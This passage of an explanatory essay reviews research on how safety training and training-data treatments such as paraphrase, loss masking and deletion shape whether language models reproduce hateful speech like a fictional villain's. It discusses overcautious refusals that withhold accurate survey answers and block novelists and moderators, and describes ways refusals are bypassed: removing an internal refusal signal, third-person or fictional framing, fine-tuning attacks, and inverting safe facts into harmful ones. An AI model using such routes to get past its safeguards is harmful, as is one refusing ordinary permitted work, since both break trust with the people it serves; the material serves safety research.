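Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation and might therefore suppress them even when a model is playing a role. Another explanation is that the models were never good at such characters. The table does not fit one version of this explanation, that villains are too rare in fiction for models to learn. Egoists are more common than paragons in the collection, yet the largest drop comes when models play egoists.

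Other explanations are more plausible. A liar is harder to write than an honest character because the writer has to keep track of what the liar says, what he wants and what everyone else believes. Models also had trouble portraying loyalty, which no safety training discourages. The average penalty for loyalty was 3.43 even in moral paragons, compared with 3.33 for cruelty in villains. The judges may also have made errors, since a deceitful character who behaves charmingly can look like a mistake to a judge checking for deceit.

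The ranking of companies does not settle the matter either. Claude models scored poorly relative to their general ability, and Yi and colleagues point to Anthropic's reputation for strong safety training. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came last, and xAI's Grok 4 got the same score as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. The researchers did not measure how strict each model was.

A better test would give the same characters to a base model and to the assistant made from it. If the base model played villains as well as it played heroes and the assistant did not, suppression would be the natural explanation. Yi and colleagues ranked only chat models. Some suppression seems likely given where the scores fall, but the benchmark can't show how much of the gap comes from it.

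Neither explanation does much to support premise 4. If the models lacked the skill, later models may acquire it. If training suppressed the skill, a different prompt or further training might bring it back.

### What a refusal leaves in place

Survey questions can show more directly what a model has available when it refuses. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models how people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa would answer such questions. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence. Models with assistant training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones.

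Whenever a model refused, the researchers looked at the first token of its reply and compared the probabilities it had given to the permitted answers. From these they computed the answer the model would have given on average, and scored it against the real survey:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (range of the scale)

On sensitive questions, the withheld answers scored higher (0.718) than the answers that models gave freely (0.690). Zahraei and colleagues call this an "alignment veto", meaning that training blocks a good answer the model has already formed.

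The difference is small, and the questions that models refused were different from the ones they answered, so the refused questions may have been easier to predict. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the difference in average accuracy did not hold up.

Changing the models' internal activity gave stronger evidence. The researchers strengthened or weakened an internal signal associated with refusal, and the refusal rate ranged from 0% to 100%. When they removed the signal, the model gave the answer that its probabilities had already favoured. They also followed one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through three successive stages of assistant training. Training raised its refusal rate on sensitive questions from 9.3% to 18.6% and then 35.7%, but did not make the answers it still gave less accurate (0.599, then 0.670 and 0.667).

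When the researchers asked how an average person from a country would respond, models refused fewer sensitive questions and their answers were more accurate. Base models, which refused little to begin with, barely improved. When models still refused under this framing, the answers they withheld were less accurate than the ones they gave. The framing apparently let models give answers they already had, without adding any knowledge.

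Asking a model to imagine being a person from that country, by contrast, made it refuse sensitive questions more often, and the third-person question improved accuracy 2.6 times as much as this prompt did. So playing a part does not always make a model more forthcoming, and a model might be more likely to refuse to speak as Torvek than to refuse to report what such a man would say. This is a guess, because choosing a number on a survey scale is very different from writing a hateful speech. In many safety tests, however, fictional requests have made models more likely to comply.

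One older explanation for the weakness of refusals is that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with the base models they came from and found that, on harmful requests, the two differed mainly in the first few tokens of the reply. A base model given the opening words of a refusal also tended to continue with a refusal.

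This is a poor fit for fiction, because a villain may not make his accusation until the third page. To make the training deeper, Qi and colleagues added examples in which a reply starts badly and then turns into a refusal, which made the models more robust. Maini and colleagues included refusals in pre-training, and their models also kept more of their safety later, though that test did not involve villains.

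### Rules for quoting and pretending

Developers do not want their models to refuse every villain and every quotation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits slurs, insults and dehumanising language about protected groups. It allows depictions of hateful content in critical, analytical or educational contexts, as long as the model does not endorse it. That rule does not mention fiction, although a separate rule on sexual content and gore makes an exception for artistic contexts. The *Model Spec* therefore seems to leave a villain's monologue against a real minority to the model's judgement.

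The examples for quotation are more specific. In one, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that dehumanises an ethnic group and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved reply gives a very short quotation, labels it as propaganda and explains how it works. The rejected reply gives the same quotation with a date and a remark that the slogan was common at the time. OpenAI wants a critical explanation as well as quotation marks and a source, but criticism does not make all content acceptable. In another example, the model may not write a recruitment pamphlet for a terrorist group even if it adds that it doesn't endorse the group's views.

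The rules are looser when the user supplies the text. A model may translate, summarise or classify a passage it would not be allowed to write, provided it adds no new harmful material. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the text gains little from a translation, and that content moderators need this kind of help. But the model may not use a title or a link to retrieve forbidden content. So the history teacher could paste in Torvek's speech and get a translation, but the model should not reproduce a real propaganda tract from memory for a user who typed only its title.

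The *Model Spec* also applies something like the use-mention distinction to commands. Instructions inside quoted text have no authority unless someone who has authority delegates it to them, so a model that reads "drive them out" in a pasted speech should not treat it as an order. The model's own earlier messages have no authority either, so a model that followed this rule would not treat its earlier bad advice as a reason to give more. This matters because some of the models that Liu and colleagues tested kept giving reckless advice when the earlier advice in a transcript seemed to be their own.

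OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, grouping the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them "philosophically and practically similar", with the most basic prohibitions unchanged. The revision is therefore unlikely to have reversed the approach to quotation. However, the Model Spec describes how models should behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow it yet (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

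Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on rules, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution's honesty standards apply to sincere assertions, so Claude is not being dishonest when it voices a liar in a role-play a user has set up. This is close to Searle's view of fiction. The constitution does not treat fiction as a general excuse, though. When a user wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude is supposed to weigh the creative work's value against the possibility that someone could use the information to do harm.

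Under both sets of rules, a model that behaves as intended will write a lot of framed speech, so Premise 4 can't depend on the model refusing all of it. The developers are in effect counting on the model to tell which frames make the speech acceptable.

### What strictness costs

A novelist who wants the schoolmaster but gets another Torvek loses the more interesting character. If every bigot in a novel shouts, readers also get no practice in noticing the quiet ones. Yi and colleagues argue that the same weakness matters in education and the social sciences, where people may want a model to simulate selfish or dishonest behaviour.

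GLM-4.6 shows that a chat model can write a subtle villain. Yi and colleagues suggest that its training may take more account of context, but they did not test whether it refused harmful requests outside fiction, so it may just be more permissive in general.

History teachers have a different problem, because their exam papers often print a propaganda speech with only its author and date, so that students have to work out the manipulation themselves. Such a page is very close to the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation. A teacher who already has the text can avoid the problem by pasting it in and asking the model to format it.

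Strictness can also remove answers on the subjects where a model is most accurate. Across the 16 countries that Zahraei and colleagues studied, the models were most accurate about what people think in Palestine and least accurate about Algeria, yet they refused most often on Palestine, in 35.2% of cases.

Moderators benefit from the rule that lets a model classify or translate pasted text. But they also need examples of abuse that nobody has posted yet, for instance to test whether a filter catches a politely worded accusation against the Ostrel. The *Model Spec* makes no exception for writing such examples, even when the purpose appears to be legitimate research, so a moderation team would have to write the test comments itself.

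Part of the reason for such a rule is that a model usually can't check who is asking. OpenAI makes this point about political persuasion, saying that a model should not tailor its arguments to a user who asks to have his own mind changed, because anyone could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate. Anyone could likewise claim to be a moderator or a novelist. If a developer accepts every such claim, impostors can choose how their requests are framed, but rejecting them all also turns away real moderators and novelists.

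## Rewriting, masking or removing harmful passages

Assistant training can teach a model to refuse to deliver Torvek's speech, but by then the base model has usually learned the speech. A developer who wants a model that understands the speech but can't deliver it has to change the training data or the way the model learns from it. If the history teacher's lesson sheet prints the whole speech and then a note on how it manipulates the crowd, a developer could treat the sheet in four ways.

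The simplest option is to leave the harmful speech unchanged. Every word inside the quotation marks then counts towards the loss, and the model learns to produce the speech after a heading of this kind. A model can also learn more from quotations than their exact wording. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents containing only occasional French phrases, such as a remark introduced by "like they say in French". Researchers could still get it to produce basic French with a suitable prompt.

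Paraphrasing replaces the speech with a description, such as a sentence explaining that the marshal wrongly blames a neighbouring people for the harvest to turn the crowd against them. The description removes Torvek's wording but keeps the accusation and marks it as false.

Loss masking keeps the sheet intact but excludes the speech's tokens from the loss. The model can still use the speech to predict the teacher's note, but it isn't trained to predict the speech itself.

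Developers can delete the speech, the whole sheet or only extra copies. Beam's developers removed duplicate and near-duplicate sequences before training to reduce memorization, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. If 5,000 pages quote the harvest speech, deduplication could leave only one copy. The model might still learn something about how Torvek talks, but it probably couldn't recite the speech.

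### A postcard turned into a conversation

Maini and colleagues tested recontextualization by scoring web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and having an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite those with scores of 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters, classroom scripts and conversations. The rewrites came to more than 100 billion tokens, which they used in training a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

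Their instructions required every sentence to be safe when read in isolation, and required an explanation beside each sensitive idea of why it was sensitive. The first requirement practically excludes quotation, because a sentence in which Torvek urges a crowd to drive people out is not safe in isolation, even with a good explanation beside it. The instructions that worked best asked for a script that a teacher could read aloud, listed "quotes" among the things to handle carefully, and told the model to avoid lines that could turn into propaganda out of context.

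One of the printed examples starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes the bodies of three Black victims, one lying below the other two, and adds that people liked to buy such postcards as souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old postcard of people hanging from trees. The parent explains that lynchings are a very painful part of the country's history and often had to do with racism.

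The original caption reported lynching without praising it, but the rewriting replaced its words anyway. The part of the conversation that Maini and colleagues print leaves out Duluth, the year and the souvenirs, and adds the trees. The souvenirs are arguably the most instructive detail on the page, because they show how ordinary people treated the murders.

Because the rewriting removes the original words, good results from training on such text support paraphrase but don't show that verbatim quotation protects anyone. To test quotation, the researchers would have had to train another model on the original passages in quotation marks, with the same explanations around them. The nearest experiment is Enkhbayar's, in which a model trained on insecure code with warnings still wrote insecure code most of the time.

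### How much the rewriting contributed

Maini and colleagues added their types of data one at a time. To make the refusals, they turned each page with a score of 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which an assistant declines a harmful request. They then turned these dialogues into short educational articles, which they call moral education.

| Pre-training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
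| Only the safest pages (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |

The researchers measured these rates after fine-tuning each model on school mathematics. Before that step, every model had received the same safety training and refused nearly all harmful requests. The table therefore shows how well the models keep refusing harmful requests after unrelated training. The test requests also came from general collections, so the rates don't show how often the models would write a villain's speech.

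Training on only the safest pages made the model more compliant than training on raw text. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, where they trained versions of OLMo 1B on different proportions of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the base model's output more toxic, but it also gave the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress afterwards.

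Adding rewritten pages to the safest pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points, but the result was only 5.2 points better than raw text. Adding refusals and moral education lowered it by a further 13.6 points. Most of the improvement over raw text therefore came from examples of how to decline and why, rather than from putting harmful passages in context. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but its gain of 5.1 points was the smallest of the three. Its row has the lowest rate because it was added last.

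The evidence that rewriting preserves knowledge is weaker. On nine standard tests, the model's average score was 42.8% with raw text, 42.7% with only the safest pages and 43.5% with the safest pages plus rewritten ones. On trivia questions alone, the scores were 35.2%, 34.6% and 33.0%. Deletion caused no visible loss that rewriting could have repaired. The tests are also probably too general to detect whether the model lost knowledge about lynching postcards.

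### Starting later in pre-training

Sam and colleagues introduced the safety data at the start of pre-training, 20% of the way through or 60% of the way through, and the best timing depended on how the model chose its output. They also trained a model on safe text alone for all 600 billion tokens. With ordinary decoding, that model was the least safe of the four base models, which agrees with the ablation.

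After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% gave the lowest attack success rate with ordinary decoding. With Safe Beam Search, which relies on the harmfulness tag, starting at the beginning was again best. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns safety lessons more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language and the world, but benefits from as much practice with the tag as possible.

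Introducing the safety data early did not make the models noticeably less capable or less likely to help. With ordinary decoding, models trained on the safety data from the beginning or after 20% of training complied with slightly more of the harmless requests. The model trained on it from the beginning answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. In the earlier ablation, training on the safest pages alone gave the slightly better trivia score. These results conflict even though the two studies used the same kind of model and largely the same data, so it is unclear whether rewriting preserves facts that deletion would lose.

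### Harmful answers from harmless facts

A model may also be able to infer what the rewriting left out. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested this in an invented world of drugs and their effects, where they controlled everything the model read. They counted the statement that a certain drug leads to heart failure as safe, because a patient may need to know it. They counted the reverse, that heart failure can be caused by this drug, as harmful, because it answers the question of how to cause heart failure.

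Researchers trained small models from scratch, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on harmless data. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, known as the attack success rate. The rate was still 43.2% when the researchers had deleted every harmful statement from the training data, evidently because the models had learned to invert the safe statements. It was 62.0% when the researchers had instead rewritten the harmful statements as descriptions of something dangerous.

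Deleting all mentions of harmful effects brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Inserting short safety verdicts after each passage, a method related to the harmfulness tag, worked better. It lowered the rate to 2.2% and kept accuracy at 75.0%.

Rewriting did better than deletion in Maini and colleagues' study but worse in Li and colleagues' study. A likely reason for the worse result is that a warning about a dangerous drug still names the drug and its effect, so the useful information survives. Li and colleagues also attacked Maini and colleagues' model, and it often failed to refuse.

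Combining two harmless kinds of text to write Torvek's speech would be the equivalent of turning a fact around. A model could learn whom Torvek blames and for what from a paraphrase, and how such speeches work from any history of propaganda. Writing a speech takes more skill than reversing a sentence, but ordinary models are much larger than these models and are trained on far more text.

### Reading the speech without practising it

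Paraphrase changes the text, while loss masking changes only what the model learns to predict. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, call their version SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. Every token xₜ gets a label lₜ, which is 1 if the token belongs to a high-risk passage and 0 otherwise. Training then lowers

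L = −Σ [(1 − lₜ) × log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + lₜ × f(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

Low-risk tokens keep the ordinary term, while the function f replaces it for high-risk tokens. Wang and colleagues tried two versions of f. In masked SLUNG, f is zero, so high-risk tokens add nothing to the loss. In unlikelihood SLUNG, f is log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the high-risk token. A token with a probability of 1% then adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one with a probability of 99% adds about 4.6. Training therefore lowers the probability of high-risk tokens, most strongly when that probability is high.

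The newspaper article about Torvek shows why masking breaks the link between frame and speech. Its ordinary loss had three groups of terms, for the opening, the quotation and the rest. Masking the quotation leaves

L(article) = −log p(opening) − log p(rest | opening, quotation)

The missing group would have made Torvek's words more probable after an opening like this. The model still learns that such reports lead up to a quotation, and what reporters write afterwards. But a user who types the same opening can't retrieve words that the article never trained the model to produce.

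With masking, the model learns about the speech from the text that follows it, because understanding a quotation helps to predict the comment on it. Order therefore matters in the opposite way from ordinary training, where a critical note after the speech comes too late to affect how the model predicts the speech. If the teacher printed her note above the masked speech and nothing below it, almost nothing would train the model to attend to the speech.

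### Toxic comments at the end of training

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, whose developers had already filtered much of the toxic text out of its data. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pre-training, but replaced some documents with about 212 million tokens of Reddit discussions that had failed the developers' toxicity filter. An automatic classifier sorted the sentences in these discussions, labelling only 34 million tokens "definitely toxic", 81 million possibly toxic and 97 million not toxic.

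Masked SLUNG dropped both the definitely toxic and the possibly toxic sentences from the loss. Unlikelihood SLUNG penalised only the definitely toxic ones, because penalising the possibly toxic ones slightly harmed the model. The researchers compared these models with the original OLMo, a model trained on all the Reddit text in the ordinary way, and a model trained on only the non-toxic Reddit sentences.

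The SLUNG paper measures recognition by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activity and testing how well it separates toxic from harmless comments. Both versions of SLUNG beat ordinary training on the same text. The original model did worst, and training on only the non-toxic Reddit sentences did not help. SLUNG's advantage over ordinary training is surprising, since both read the same words. It may arise because a masked model uses its representation of a toxic word only to predict later harmless words, not more toxic ones.

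To measure how toxic the models' output was, the researchers had them continue 2,000 openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Ordinary training on the Reddit text produced clearly the most toxic continuations, and both versions of SLUNG avoided most of that increase. The pattern held after all the models were trained to follow instructions. In shorter runs with up to 320 million tokens of toxic documents, adding more of this text made the masked model better at recognizing toxicity, and it raised the toxicity of that model's output much less than it did with ordinary training.

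Masking did not visibly hurt the model's performance on ordinary text. The penalty in unlikelihood SLUNG made the model somewhat worse at predicting harmless Reddit comments, presumably because it pushed the model away from Reddit's style as a whole. A developer who penalised Torvek's speech might similarly get a model that is bad at writing any political speech.

These results concern toxic text added at the end of training to a model that had already learned to write. They don't show what a model would be like if its developers had masked such passages from the start. Wang and colleagues also did not separate use from mention, so they treated a comment that quoted an insult to object to it the same way as the insult itself.

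### Invented authors without their names

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers to questions about fictional authors. They labelled the authors' names as high-risk and everything else as low-risk. They then asked the model the questions and counted how often a reply contained a name and how often it was fully correct.

| Training | Replies with a name | Fully correct replies |
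|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The models trained with SLUNG had learned facts about people but rarely named them, writing "she" or "he" or restructuring the sentence instead. A model might similarly be able to explain whom Torvek blamed and why the accusation was false without repeating his phrases. It would lose some accuracy, as these models did, and avoiding the wording of a speech is much harder than avoiding a name.

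The untrained model used names most often, although it had never learned them, because it copied them from the questions. Masked SLUNG suppressed this copying, but in a narrow fine-tuning task that never rewarded the model for writing an author's name. Ordinary pre-training constantly rewards repetition, such as when an article reuses a name or phrase. A user who pasted in Torvek's speech could therefore probably still get a model to repeat it, even if the developers had masked it. Suppressing that repetition too would prevent the model from translating the speech for the teacher or summarizing it for the moderator.

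### Copies that the labels miss

Masking protects only against passages that somebody has found and labelled. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on exact strings, using invented account numbers, usernames and similar values placed in computer code. Each value appeared in about a hundred examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, prompting the model with the beginning of each value recovered an approximate version of 66.3% of the values, compared with 21% after moderate masking and 2.3% at the strictest setting. Masking the same number of tokens at random did not help.

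Tyagi and colleagues found the values by looking for text that surprised another language model. This suits a random account number but not a famous speech, which that model has probably read. They also point out that two methods can mask the same share of unwanted tokens but differ in risk if one misses every occurrence of a particular value. A model could learn a famous speech even if only a small share of the copies is missed. If 5,000 pages quote Torvek and a classifier finds 99% of the quotations, the remaining 50 copies still count towards the loss. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, 16 copies were enough for measurable recitation by one model, though a model trained on more text would need more.

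Rathi and Radford studied labelling errors, using medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made their filtering much less effective. In larger models, flagging more text than necessary compensated for a weak classifier, but the models also lost some harmless knowledge. Medical terms are easier to find than hateful speech. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on its context. The kindly schoolmaster who sighs about the Ostrel uses only ordinary words, so his remark would probably get the label 0 and count towards the loss as usual.

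A developer who only wants to prevent recitation doesn't need a classifier. Goldfish loss masks a small share of tokens throughout the data, chosen by a fixed rule from the words before them, so identical copies of a passage always have the same gaps. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes masking 2% of tokens this way with no loss of general performance. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested how well an 8-billion-parameter model reproduced passages it had seen 128 times, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Scores were mostly above 0.95 after ordinary training and stayed below 0.4 with Goldfish loss. But a model trained with 2% of tokens masked still learns to predict the other 98% of Torvek's words, so it can pick up his accusations and his manner.

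### New speeches and relearned ones

Masking can suppress a style as well as exact words if the style appears in recognisable places. Tyagi and colleagues also gave invented programmers harmless habits, such as adding unnecessary parentheses. After ordinary fine-tuning, these habits appeared in the model's new code in 24% of tasks, and masking lowered this to 1.3%. Torvek's style has no such fixed places, and a model can learn the same contempt, grievance and rhythm from thousands of other speakers even if one speech is masked. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their models would resist users who deliberately sought toxic text, and left this to future work.

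Rathi and Radford compared masking directly with deletion. In one set of models they masked medical words, in another they replaced them with a blank token, and in a third they deleted whole medical documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical text until it matched a model trained on all the data. Among the largest models, the one with masked words needed about twice as much of this text as the one with deleted documents, and the one with blanked words needed about four times as much as the one with masked words.

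Deleting documents worked worst partly because it leaves medical passages in documents about other subjects. Masking probably did worse than blanking because a model trained with masking still receives the words as input and forms some representation of them. If so, the understanding that makes masking attractive also makes the missing ability easier to restore, which is a drawback for a model that anyone can download and fine-tune.

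The models with blanked words also learned to refuse medical questions roughly twice as readily as the ordinary model, while those with masked words refused slightly less often. Rathi and Radford think the blanked models simply learned to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. They caution that toxicity is different, because a model will also have seen the words of a toxic sentence in harmless sentences. Success with medicine is therefore a poor guide to what blanking out hateful speech would achieve.

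### The treatments side by side

No experiment has applied all the treatments to the same hateful passages, so the comparison combines results on books, toxic comments, private data and invented facts. In the table, "measured" means researchers tested something close to the outcome, and "inferred" means the entry extends their results to speech like Torvek's.

| Treatment | Verbatim recall | New composition | Leakage | Retained understanding |
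|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote in full | High with many copies (measured on books) | Likely (measured for insecure code, inferred for speech) | Some (measured for characters' conduct) | Better recognition of toxicity than after deletion (measured) |
| Paraphrase | Close to none (inferred) | Possible (measured with invented drugs) | Not of the words, perhaps of the accusation (inferred) | General test scores unchanged (measured), details of the passage at risk (inferred) |
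| Mask the loss | Low if the labels catch nearly every copy (measured on private values) | Less toxic text than after ordinary training (measured), new villains still possible (inferred) | Probably low (inferred) | Best recognition of toxicity (measured) |
| Delete | Close to none if near-copies go too (measured on web text) | Possible unless related facts go too (measured with invented drugs) | None from this speech (inferred) | Weakest recognition of toxicity (measured) |

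The entry on verbatim recall after paraphrase is based on Kirchenbauer and colleagues' finding that models almost never completed invented documents they had not trained on, even after memorizing related ones. The condition about near-copies matters for deletion because removing only the exact copies of memorized passages leaves a significant share of them recoverable. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirmed this on another model.

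A developer can treat each document differently. Masking suits the lesson sheet because the model can still learn from the note after the speech. A bare copy of the speech on a forum has no such note, so masking it would teach the model little, and the developer could delete it or add an explanation. The novel is more difficult. Masking the speech would keep the crowd's reaction and the fate of the Ostrel, but a model that is never trained to produce villains' speech would presumably become worse at writing it, and many of the people who ask for villains are novelists.
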